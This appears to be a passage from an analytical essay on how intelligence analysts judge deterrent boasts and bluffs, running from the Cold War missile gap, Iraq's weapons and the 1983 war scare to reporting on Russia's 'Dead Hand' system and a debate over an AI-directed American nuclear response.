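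The bomber scare also illustrates the difference between a signal and an index. In July 1955, American attachés at a Moscow air show counted 28 of the new Bison bombers, and the Air Force assumed that about twice as many existed. Some analysts later wondered whether the same planes had flown past twice, though nobody has confirmed this. CIA economists instead looked at photographs of the tail numbers, which ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. They concluded that the factory built Bisons in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force assumed, and so was producing about half as many as officially estimated. Soviet officials had arranged the flypast for an audience but apparently hadn't thought about what analysts could learn from the tail numbers.

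Similar clues weakened the missile forecasts. In late 1958 a panel of outside experts expected 20 to 30 more Soviet ICBM tests by the following July. By August 1959 there had been only 15, and the panel decided that the program was "deliberate" and not a crash effort. Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA branch working on the problem, calculated that 500 operational missiles would require as many as 500,000 construction workers and numerous factories. Nobody found signs of an effort that large. The Air Force replied that the searchers were missing the evidence, which was possible because U-2s had photographed only part of the Soviet Union.

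To settle the argument, analysts had to show that the suspected missiles weren't there, which required pictures of every place they might be. In August 1960 the first successful Corona spy satellite brought back more usable photography than all 24 U-2 flights over the Soviet Union. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, called the missile gap a hoax. His word alone wasn't enough, but it was consistent with the satellites' failure to find the missiles. In September the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force still dissented, and Day's *Of myths and missiles* dates the definitive proof to a satellite mission late that year.

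### Iraq's missing weapons

In December 2002 Iraq's government declared to the United Nations that it had no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The United States did not believe this and invaded three months later. The American-led Iraq Survey Group then searched the country and questioned its captured leaders. *Regime Strategic Intent*, part of the group's 2004 report, known as the Duelfer Report, covers Saddam Hussein's motives. The group found no evidence that Saddam had stocks of such weapons in 2003, though it did not rule out that a militarily insignificant number remained. Iraq had essentially lost its arsenal in 1991.

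So the official statement was largely true, and Iraq's behavior over the years had misled foreigners. The Duelfer report attributes much of that behavior to Saddam's concern about Iran. He believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iranian offensives in the 1980s, and that fear of his weapons had kept the American-led coalition out of Baghdad in 1991. After that he wanted the UN sanctions lifted, which required proving that he had disarmed, but he thought that proof would expose his weakness to Iran. He compared inspections to a blow on a warrior's wrist, which can disable a strong arm. He also thought that the UN's failure to reach a firm conclusion made Iran more cautious.

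This is the "deterrence by doubt" of Baliga and Sjöström's model, except that the doubt also provoked a second adversary, the United States, instead of deterring it. Saddam didn't take that threat seriously enough because he thought the United States was too afraid of casualties to invade.

The evidence for a deliberate bluff is thinner than its fame suggests. According to a former minister, Saddam never talked openly about bluffing, and a cousin who advised him said that he never discussed deception as a policy. The survey group relied heavily on prisoners who feared prosecution. It also found duller reasons for much of the behavior that had looked so suspicious:

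- In 1998 Saddam kept inspectors out of a party headquarters because he thought they could pinpoint his location for American bombers.
- Iraq refused to hand over an air force document on its past use of chemical weapons, partly for fear that Iran would sue.
- Officials hid papers about illegal purchases of conventional arms, and others about prisoners and human rights abuses.
- The army kept moving air-defense equipment around to protect it from cruise missiles. It did not occur to the committee in charge that this would look suspicious, according to Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister.

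Outsiders who took all this as evidence of hidden weapons assumed that a country without them would have behaved differently. Suppose an analyst began with even odds and thought an armed Iraq would obstruct inspectors 90% of the time and an unarmed one 20% of the time. Obstruction would then raise the probability of hidden weapons to 82%. If an unarmed Iraq would have obstructed inspectors 80% of the time, for the reasons above, it would raise the probability only to 53%. These numbers are invented, but the outsiders made roughly this mistake.

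The mistake was understandable, because Iraq had fabricated an elaborate cover story for its main biological weapons plant and had admitted to the program only in 1995. The survey group also concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild his arsenal once sanctions ended, so foreigners who suspected his intentions were right. But they wrongly inferred from his wish for the weapons that he already had them. Theodore Postol reasons in much the same way when he infers from Russia's poor satellites that it probably has automated retaliation.

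Senior Iraqis were confused too. Saddam had hinted to his generals that he had "something in his hand", and many of them believed in a hidden capability until December 2002, when he told them there was none and morale quickly dropped. Abd-al-Tawab Huwaysh, the minister for military industry, knew as much about the subject as almost anyone. Yet when President George W. Bush threatened Iraq that autumn, even he began to wonder whether Saddam had hidden something. He couldn't see why the Americans would be so sure without irrefutable information, but their confidence rested partly on how Iraq behaved.

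If a spy had asked an Iraqi general about chemical weapons in the summer of 2002, the general might therefore have given a false answer that he believed. This is a reason for caution about General Korobushin, who told John Hines in 1992 that an automatic launch system was in place, because he too could have been honestly mistaken.

PBS (2004) reported that Duelfer had expected to find more than he did. He called Iraq's decision to admit the inspectors a "key indicator" that it had no large stockpiles. In signaling theory, this is a costly signal, because inspections are much more dangerous for a government with something to hide. The inspectors made 731 visits to 411 sites before the war. But by then most American officials had made up their minds, and Iraq's uneven cooperation let them keep their view.

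### The Soviet war scare of 1983

Soviet leaders repeatedly said in 1983 that they feared a nuclear war. In June, General Secretary Yuri Andropov told the American envoy Averell Harriman four times that the two countries might get into one through miscalculation (Jones 2013, *The 1983 War Scare*). From November 7 to 11, NATO held an exercise called Able Archer 83, which simulated the change from conventional to nuclear war. Some Soviet forces went on alert.

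American officials had a sensible reason to doubt that the Soviet alarm was real, because the Soviet Union was trying to keep Pershing II missiles out of West Germany and frightening Europeans might have helped. In early 1984 John McMahon, the acting director of the CIA, wrote that Soviet leaders had used international tension before to mobilize their own people. Fritz Ermarth, who wrote the CIA's first analysis of the war scare, thought the agency had read enough Soviet "military cook books" to know when the Soviets were preparing for a real confrontation and when they were "just rattling their pots and pans". President Reagan was less certain. In March 1984 he was ready to ask his ambassador to Moscow whether Soviet leaders really feared the United States or whether "all the huffing and puffing" was propaganda, but nobody has found a record of the answer.

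In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that reviews intelligence work for the White House, judged that the fear may have been real after all. The National Security Archive (2018), a research group in Washington, later published secret speeches from the Ukrainian archives of the KGB, the Soviet security service. In March and May 1981 Andropov, then head of the KGB, told its officers that their main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. In the resulting operation, RYaN (from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack"), officers abroad watched government buildings, shelters and blood banks.

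These papers deserve more weight than what Andropov said to Harriman. A secret speech to KGB officers could not frighten West German voters, and a government doesn't usually send spies to count blood supplies only to appear worried about an attack. But an order to watch for an attack shows only that leaders thought one was possible. Andropov told the East German security minister that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one, though he added, "Maybe I am wrong."

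The Soviet defense minister, Dmitry Ustinov, warned soon after Able Archer that NATO exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from preparations for a real attack. His warning appeared in *Pravda*, so it may have been meant for foreigners. In February 1984, however, a confidential journal of the Soviet General Staff carried much the same warning for its own officers. Viktor Yesin, who 35 years later told a Russian weekly that Perimeter had been improved, was serving in the missile forces during Able Archer. He recalled that his unit and others went on "combat alert" but that he never got close to launching.

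Historians still disagree about how dangerous this was. Some call it a "war scare that wasn't". The National Security Archive rejects that view, though it accepts that there is no evidence of an imminent Soviet launch. Robert Gates, who ran the CIA's analysis at the time, later decided that the Soviets had not been "crying wolf", though they may not have expected an attack that November. Ermarth has stood by his original judgment. Benjamin Fischer, a CIA historian, called the Soviet fears exaggerated but "scarcely insane". He also found nothing from the Kremlin itself to confirm a fear of imminent war, and noted that senior Soviet leaders said they had never heard of Able Archer.

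Jones answers that last point well. Soviet officers knew the exercise as part of a larger series called Autumn Forge. Marshal Akhromeev, who later rejected the automatic launch trigger, told an interviewer that he didn't remember Able Archer, but that "the most dangerous military exercises were Autumn Forge and Reforger". (Reforger was the part in which American troops flew to Europe.) An interviewer who asked him only about Able Archer would have recorded a denial.

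The skeptics make a better point about sources. For years most accounts depended on Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, and some historians complained of an "echo chamber" in which everyone cited the same thin evidence. A Czechoslovak intelligence officer partly supported his account, and the KGB speeches now confirm much of what he said about RYaN, but not what he said about the night-by-night mood in Moscow during the exercise. It seems fairly safe to say that Andropov and the KGB really feared an American first strike in those years, but the evidence that they expected one in November 1983 is much weaker.

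If so, the analysts of 1984 were right about the motive but drew too much from it. A Soviet government trying to stop the Pershings would have sounded alarmed whether or not it was afraid, so its public alarm was poor evidence of fear, but it wasn't evidence of calm either. To judge whether Soviet leaders were frightened, the analysts also needed to know that the US military had been trying to frighten them. In the spring of 1983, American naval aircraft probably flew over a Soviet-held island during a simulated bombing run. A history by the US National Security Agency says that such operations near Soviet borders "were calculated to induce paranoia, and they did".

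Dismissing a real fear can also be more dangerous than believing a boast. Fischer argued that by dismissing Soviet fears, the United States left itself open to a preemptive strike based on bad information. Putin's complaint that American missiles in Europe could reach Moscow in 10 to 12 minutes is useful to him, as Andropov's warnings were to Andropov, and he may mean it too.

### Listening to Goebbels

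During the Second World War, the American government employed analysts to infer German leaders' plans from German radio broadcasts. They began by counting words. According to CIA's *Research and Propaganda Analysis Methodology*, Harold Graves, who helped organize the service, recalled that he did not know how to start until someone told him that a scientific analyst should classify and quantify. The analysts soon found that they could spot patterns and draw inferences without counting.

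Alexander George, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, later checked their work. He set out the problem in *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis* (George 1955) and published his full study as a book in 1959. CIA's *Propaganda Analysis, by Alexander L. George*, a review of that book, explains that he reconstructed the analysts' reasoning in 20 case studies and compared their conclusions with captured German records. Most of the inferences he could score were accurate.

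The method assumes that a propagandist has a reason for each broadcast. The analyst lists possible explanations for why this speaker would say this to this audience now, then rules out those that conflict with the military situation or the speaker's known habits. The remaining explanations may reveal what the leadership knows or expects, even if the broadcast is dishonest. Small changes in wording matter a great deal, and so do differences in what the propagandist tells each audience.

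British analysts used this method when Joseph Goebbels, the German propaganda minister, kept promising secret weapons. They assumed that he would not deliberately mislead the German people about an increase in German power, because the lie would backfire when nothing happened. From this they concluded that Germany had some kind of new weapon. They also estimated that he would not risk promising retaliation more than about three months ahead, which gave them a rough date for it.

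TIME's *One Fell Stroke* reported a poll of ordinary readers in Britain in which 59% thought the Germans were bluffing about their secret weapon. According to TIME, two London papers had called an earlier threat by Goebbels pure propaganda. The threat was propaganda, but the weapon was real, and the first V-1 flying bombs hit London in June 1944.

The assumption about Goebbels covered only what he expected. Engineers could fall short of his expectations, so the promises went on for months before the first attack. The assumption also didn't rule out exaggeration about what the weapon could do. In *The Question of Revenge*, Goebbels (1944) told his readers that the V-1 had struck the English with "paralyzing fear".

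It is also hard to say how much the propaganda added to what the British already knew. A British intelligence report of June 1943 described German work on long-range rockets from other evidence (the report is reproduced in GHDI, an online collection of German historical documents). Spies and photographs pointed the same way as the propaganda, so an inference from a speech is less impressive than it looks on its own.

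The American analysts did less well on the secret weapons. They also missed German thinking about an Allied landing in North Africa in 1942, although they had the same kind of material as their more successful colleagues. According to the CIA review, nobody had briefed them to look for signs of such thinking, so they kept searching the broadcasts for German worries about a landing across the English Channel or in northern Europe.

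The method worked because German radio produced a steady stream of text in which analysts could notice changes, and because they had learned the rules that Goebbels followed. Events or captured records also eventually showed whether they were right. Russian officials with different jobs have made only a few remarks about Perimeter, years apart. Chinese officials repeat approved phrases so faithfully that a change may mean something, as when "lean and effective" disappeared in 2021 and came back in 2025. But a phrase about the size or quality of the whole force reveals little about who or what gives the launch order.

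The assumption about Goebbels applies least well to Russia. He had to be careful about promising a weapon because Germans under bombardment would notice if none appeared, whereas only a nuclear war would test a Russian claim of automatic retaliation.

### How far the cases carry over

An ICBM force needs factories, railways and hundreds of thousands of workers, and a chemical arsenal needs production lines, storage sites and trained handlers. An automatic mode at a reserve command post leaves no such traces, so a satellite survey like the one that settled the missile gap debate wouldn't reveal it. Perimeter stayed secret until insiders talked, and their accounts conflicted.

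The missile gap question was settled within about four years of Khrushchev's first boasts. The Iraq Survey Group needed a little over a year, with the country occupied and its leaders in prison. Historians are still arguing about Soviet fear in 1983, after decades of interviews and declassified papers. That dispute is about what people were thinking, which is about as hard to observe as the logic of a command system. Disputes about the automatic mode will probably resemble it more than the missile gap, unless someone produces a manual or a wiring diagram.

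We also can't use these cases to calculate how often analysts go wrong. People remember the missile gap and Iraq because the mistakes were so large. Boasts that analysts correctly ignored get less attention, and bluffs that nobody ever exposed can't be on the list. To get an error rate, a historian would have to take something like every new weapon that Soviet leaders announced between 1957 and 1990, record what American analysts concluded about each, and find out which ones were real. George came closest to doing this, but even he could score only the inferences that German records happened to settle.

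## How deterrent claims are repeated in the press, risk models and policy proposals

The wartime analysts whom George studied worked from the German broadcasts themselves, but most people with a view about the Dead Hand have not read General Khalin's articles or the Belyakov memorandum. They know the subject from news stories, think-tank reports and policy articles, which often leave out a condition that was in the original.

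### How an upgrade became a revival

Khalin had written that the command post in the Urals could work in automatic mode, and procurement records showed that builders had greatly enlarged it. Danwatch published this on September 26, 2026, and wrote in the headline that Russia had "reactivated a top-secret doomsday system". The journalists inferred "reactivated" from their belief that the site had been dormant. The Dossier Center, which had worked on the same investigation, avoided the word, as Podvig pointed out. The *Sunday Times* presented the reactivation as Putin's personal decision. In the passages translated in InternetUA's *Deep Under the Urals They Hide the "Dead Hand"* (2026), a Ukrainian news item, he has revived a Cold War program while preparing for an attack by the West.

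The *Sunday Times* also quoted Andy Weber, a senior Pentagon official under President Obama, who called Putin very paranoid about strikes on the leadership. Podvig rejects that reading too, because a command system that can survive an attack is "a normal and even essential part" of running a nuclear force. Weber may be right about Putin, but the steel and cement are not evidence of that, because a government that wasn't paranoid would also want its command post to survive.

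UNITED24 Media's *Russia Revives Secret Nuclear Bunker Built to Launch Retaliatory Strike* kept the idea of a revival but applied it to the bunker. The New Voice of Ukraine wrote that Russia "upgrades" a bunker "tied to" the Dead Hand, which is about what the evidence supports.

More seriously, some headlines and subtitles left out the human role. Khodorkovsky explained in his text that the system could retaliate without a final human decision only after the leadership had put it into the right mode. His subtitle omitted that condition and stated that the system "can now retaliate without human involvement". In Greece, Golovan (2026) wrote in her summary of *Russia Modernizes Secret Nuclear War Facility in the Urals* that Russia "appears" to be upgrading the system, but the headline described the Dead Hand as launching intercontinental missiles without human intervention. Someone who read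 only the headlines would have thought that a machine now controls Russia's missiles, which neither Khalin nor the investigators had claimed.

### Russian newspapers cite Western ones

On September 27, the Russian government's newspaper, *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, reported that the army had modernized its system of automatic nuclear retaliation. The article, Esina's *Russia Has Modernized the "Perimeter" Nuclear Retaliation System* (2026), cites British and Danish journalists. The story came from a Russian procurement database and was reported in Denmark before it reached the Moscow press. No Russian official had confirmed it, although a foreign analyst could easily take a report in the government's newspaper for official confirmation. The next day, Rodina's *Russia Has Modernized the Soviet Nuclear System "Perimeter"* (2026), from a history magazine linked to the same newspaper, repeated the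 modernization as fact and also credited the Danish outlet Danwatch.

Esina then added, without naming a source, that an autonomous system based on artificial intelligence decides whether to launch the command missiles. Ryabikhin had passed on a similar story in 2019 but called it unconfirmed. Esina also described the timer mode as current, although Podvig says Soviet planners abandoned it. She quoted a developer named "Vladimir Yarynin" as saying he knew no reliable way to disable the system. The name is apparently a garbled version of Valery Yarynich, the main witness for the claim that a human makes the launch decision.

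In December, *Insurance against apocalypse*, an article in the Belarusian state newspaper SB News, mocked the claim about AI as "another horror story about Skynet", the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, and blamed the *Sunday Times* for it. The claim appears in *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* but not in the long passages of the British report that InternetUA translated, though the *Sunday Times* may have made it elsewhere. SB News called the British report "clearly propagandistic" but insisted that Perimeter's existence was "a confirmed fact". It offered no new evidence for this, citing only General Karakayev's statement of 2011 and Yesin's interview of 2018.

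Other Russian outlets disagreed about almost everything else:

- Life.ru's *The West Takes Fright at the Modernization of Russia's "Dead Hand"* (2026) turned the story into one about Western fear. The site receives money from a Russian ministry.
- The business radio station behind BFM.ru's *The Times* (2026) used "activated again" in its headline. Underneath, it kept the caveat that nobody could confirm the exact purpose of parts of the site, and cited a Russian academician who considered foreign reports about the system mostly guesswork.
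- Tyulyubaeva (2026), in *Expert Khodarenok Explains the Purpose of Russia's "Perimeter" System*, on the state broadcaster's site, quoted a colonel who promised that Perimeter would set off the nuclear forces if an attack cut contact with the leadership. He didn't mention a human decision. The same site had reported that the system had never been off.
- Ikodinović (2026), in *Secret Bunker, "Dead Hand" and New Russian Nuclear Weapons*, for the Serbian edition of the state outlet Sputnik, quoted the military analyst Leonkov, who called the reactivation story untrue. He added that Perimeter doesn't fit Russia's current doctrine, because Russia would respond before its leaders were dead.

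If the government had planned the disclosure as a signal, its media would probably have agreed on whether Russia needs the system. The contradictions suggest that editors were reacting to foreign news by quoting whichever expert was available. They are only weak evidence against a plan, since a government could leave the details to its editors and still benefit from the publicity.

By December, outlets in at least seven countries had carried the story. Their information about the recent upgrade came mainly from the articles by Khalin and Colonel Andreyev, the procurement records, and pictures of the site, so the repetition added no independent evidence. The story's publication in *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* suggests that the Russian government did not find it harmful, since it could have kept it out. That is not good evidence of an automatic mode, because a story that makes retaliation look certain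 is useful to Russia whether or not the mode exists.

Putin had made two other relevant statements. In 2020 he announced that a new nuclear command bunker was nearly finished, according to The War Zone's *Putin Reveals Existence Of New Nuclear Command Bunker*. That announcement, made years before the investigation, was independent evidence of construction but not of automation. On October 1, 2026, SB News reported, he said that the false alarm of 1983 could have ended very differently with artificial intelligence in Stanislav Petrov's place. The remark was easy to make and concerned the assessment of warnings, so it isn't proof of how Perimeter works. But Putin can order a launch, and his remark is hard to reconcile with his government's newspaper's claim that AI is in charge of the command missiles.

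### The Dead Hand in a risk model

Claims about the Dead Hand also feed into formal studies of how a nuclear war might start. Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?* (RAND Corporation, 2016) examines three routes to a war that neither the United States nor Russia intends: a false alarm in an early-warning system, the escalation of a conventional war, and the Dead Hand mistaking something else for an American nuclear attack.

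Barrett draws each route as a fault tree, a diagram that starts with the disaster and works down to the events that would have to happen first. For the Dead Hand, five conditions must all hold:

1. A working Perimeter system exists.
2. Russian leaders believe they are in a crisis with the United States.
3. They activate the system.
4. It receives false signs of a nuclear attack.
5. The operator lets the launch proceed.

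The fourth condition needs a separate cause, something that looks like a nuclear explosion near Moscow at about the time communications fail. Barrett suggests a terrorist bomb or a meteoroid. About eight asteroids a year explode in the atmosphere with the energy of at least a kiloton of TNT. In October 1990, American satellites registered one over the Pacific as a possible nuclear event, and the Defense Department took several months to identify it. Very few asteroids will explode near Moscow, let alone during a crisis and a communications failure.

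In his introduction, Barrett calls the Dead Hand "an automated system" that allows a launch without real-time commands from national leaders. Eight pages later, he explains that a person in a bunker would make the final decision with little information. The descriptions are compatible in the Russian sense of "automated", which allows for a human decision, but an English-speaking reader who stops at the introduction will probably think a machine decides whether to launch.

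He notes that Western analysts disagree about how fully the Soviet Union deployed the system, and he states its existence as a condition instead of assuming it. For his description of how it works, he cites Blair, Yarynich, Podvig, Thompson and David Hoffman, the American journalist who wrote *The Dead Hand*. At least three of these five sources depend heavily on Yarynich's account, because he was also Blair's source and one of Thompson's main witnesses.

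Barrett assigns no probabilities. Some invented ones show how much the result depends on what an analyst believes about automation. Suppose that Perimeter exists, that a crisis occurs in 10% of years, that Russia activates the system in half of those crises, and that false signs of attack then appear once in a thousand times. Multiplying these gives a yearly chance of 1 in 20,000 that the operator faces a false attack. The chance of a mistaken launch is then:

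| How often the operator would let it proceed | A person certainly decides | 20% chance that the mode is automatic | The mode is certainly automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| One time in ten | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 71,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

Automation matters little if the operator would usually obey the indicators, but it makes the risk ten times greater if the operator would usually refuse. In the second row, an analyst who raised the probability of automation from 20% to 23% because of a public boast would put the risk at about 1 in 65,000. An analyst who took the boast as true would put it at 1 in 20,000, and in the diagram that figure would look like a finding about Russian equipment.

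It is even uncertain whether Perimeter raises or lowers the risk of war. Barrett cites Blair's view that a Dead Hand could be less dangerous than launch on warning, because it lets leaders wait. The system would then open the third route to war but make the first less likely. Adding up the three routes without allowing for this would overstate the danger of Perimeter.

### A proposal for an American Dead Hand

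In August 2019, two American deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed that the United States consider its own automated response. Their article, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, appeared in the online magazine *War on the Rocks*, and Air University, the US Air Force's center for military education, also carries it.

The paper's title suggests a proposal to copy the Soviet Union, but the paper has only a few sentences on Perimeter. It cites Hoffman's book for the claim that the system became "ultrafast and automated" once the leadership gave the order, and Yesin's interview for the claim that it was improved and functioning. It keeps the condition that leaders would activate Perimeter only in exceptional circumstances. But it leaves out Yesin's complaint that by the time Perimeter was working, Russia would have few weapons left to launch, so he appears to vouch for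 a system he doubted was enough. It also gives him a more senior post than he held, calling him a former commander of the missile forces when he had led their main staff.

They also write that the United States, after learning about Perimeter, signaled to the Soviet Union that it would not directly target the leadership. This would be strong evidence that a Dead Hand deters, if true, but they cite no source for it. Blair's disclosure came almost two years after the Soviet Union dissolved, and George Shultz said he had never heard of the system. The claim is still possible, because American intelligence may have known more than Shultz did.

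They argue mainly that the president may have too little time to respond to an attack. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States and a submarine-launched one about 15, and they cite a RAND engineer who thought a hypersonic cruise missile might leave only six minutes. They fear that hypersonic or stealthy cruise missiles could disable American command before the president decides. In their proposal, the president would choose responses in advance, and an AI system would detect the attack, pick the response that fits and direct it.

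Lowther and McGiffin acknowledge that the American system they propose would go further than Perimeter, since it would choose the response from its own assessment of the incoming threat. Perimeter allowed Soviet leaders to wait for nuclear explosions, whereas the American system would act before any occurred. It would automate the assessment of warnings, which is the step that worries Podvig most.

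The argument would be much the same without the paragraph on Perimeter. Russian advertising influenced it more through the list of threats, which includes Poseidon and Avangard, two of the weapons Putin presented in his 2018 speech. An analyst who discounted every boast about Perimeter could still accept Russia's claims about its missiles and arrive at the same proposal.

The two men were less committed to an AI system than their title implies. They list three alternatives: forces better able to survive a first strike, a policy of striking first when intelligence indicates an imminent attack, and missiles placed close to an adversary's borders to push it into arms control. They call AI "no panacea" and concede that a machine can't learn nuclear war by repetition, as it learned Go. They also say that choosing among the options is not their primary concern.

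Michael Horowitz gave the main replies in *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Besides the lack of real attacks to train a system on, he worried about automation bias, the tendency to trust what a machine reports. Field describes a study of pilots who said they wouldn't believe an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence. In simulations they did believe it, and afterward they remembered supporting evidence that had never existed. Horowitz feared that "the Petrov of the future doesn't use his judgment", or that there would be no Petrov at all.

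Horowitz also objected that the United States doesn't need a faster response, because it can retaliate after absorbing an attack. Lowther and McGiffin answer that a second strike means a first strike has already happened. That is true, but a faster response wouldn't stop warheads already in flight. Speed helps mainly if the attack would leave nobody able to give the order, and a command system that survives the attack solves that problem without a computer that judges warnings. Horowitz's argument is stronger as long as American submarines stay hard to find and can still receive orders.

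### When assuming the worst is prudent

A military planner could fairly object that weighing the evidence is unnecessary. If there is even a small chance that a machine would answer an attack on Moscow with hundreds of warheads, the planner should act as if it exists, because wrongly dismissing it could lead to a nuclear war, while the precautions may at worst be wasted.

This is a good argument for precautions that help whether or not Khalin is right. Barrett recommends that the United States reduce any appearance of preparing a disabling first strike and consider avoiding weapons that seem designed to cut Russian command links. These steps would make Russian leaders less likely to activate the Dead Hand, if it exists, and less likely to launch on a false warning even if it doesn't.

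Such restraint has drawbacks. Barrett warns that if other countries see the United States becoming more worried about nuclear risks, they may have more reason to try nuclear blackmail. Planners who always give way to unproven claims encourage governments to make more of them. The United States might also give up weapons it would want in a war. These drawbacks seem acceptable when the precaution is modest and the danger is this large, but they grow with each concession.

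The same argument is much weaker as a reason to automate. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 23% chance that Russia has an automatic mode. An American automatic system would add its own risk of a mistaken launch whether or not Russia has one, and it wouldn't disable a Russian system that did exist. The planner's worst case should therefore include a failure of the American system.

The United States has not officially chosen to build an automatic system, and in 2025 it repeated its pledge to keep humans in control. If it built one in response to a Russian bluff, Russian planners would have a new reason to build the system they had only claimed to have.
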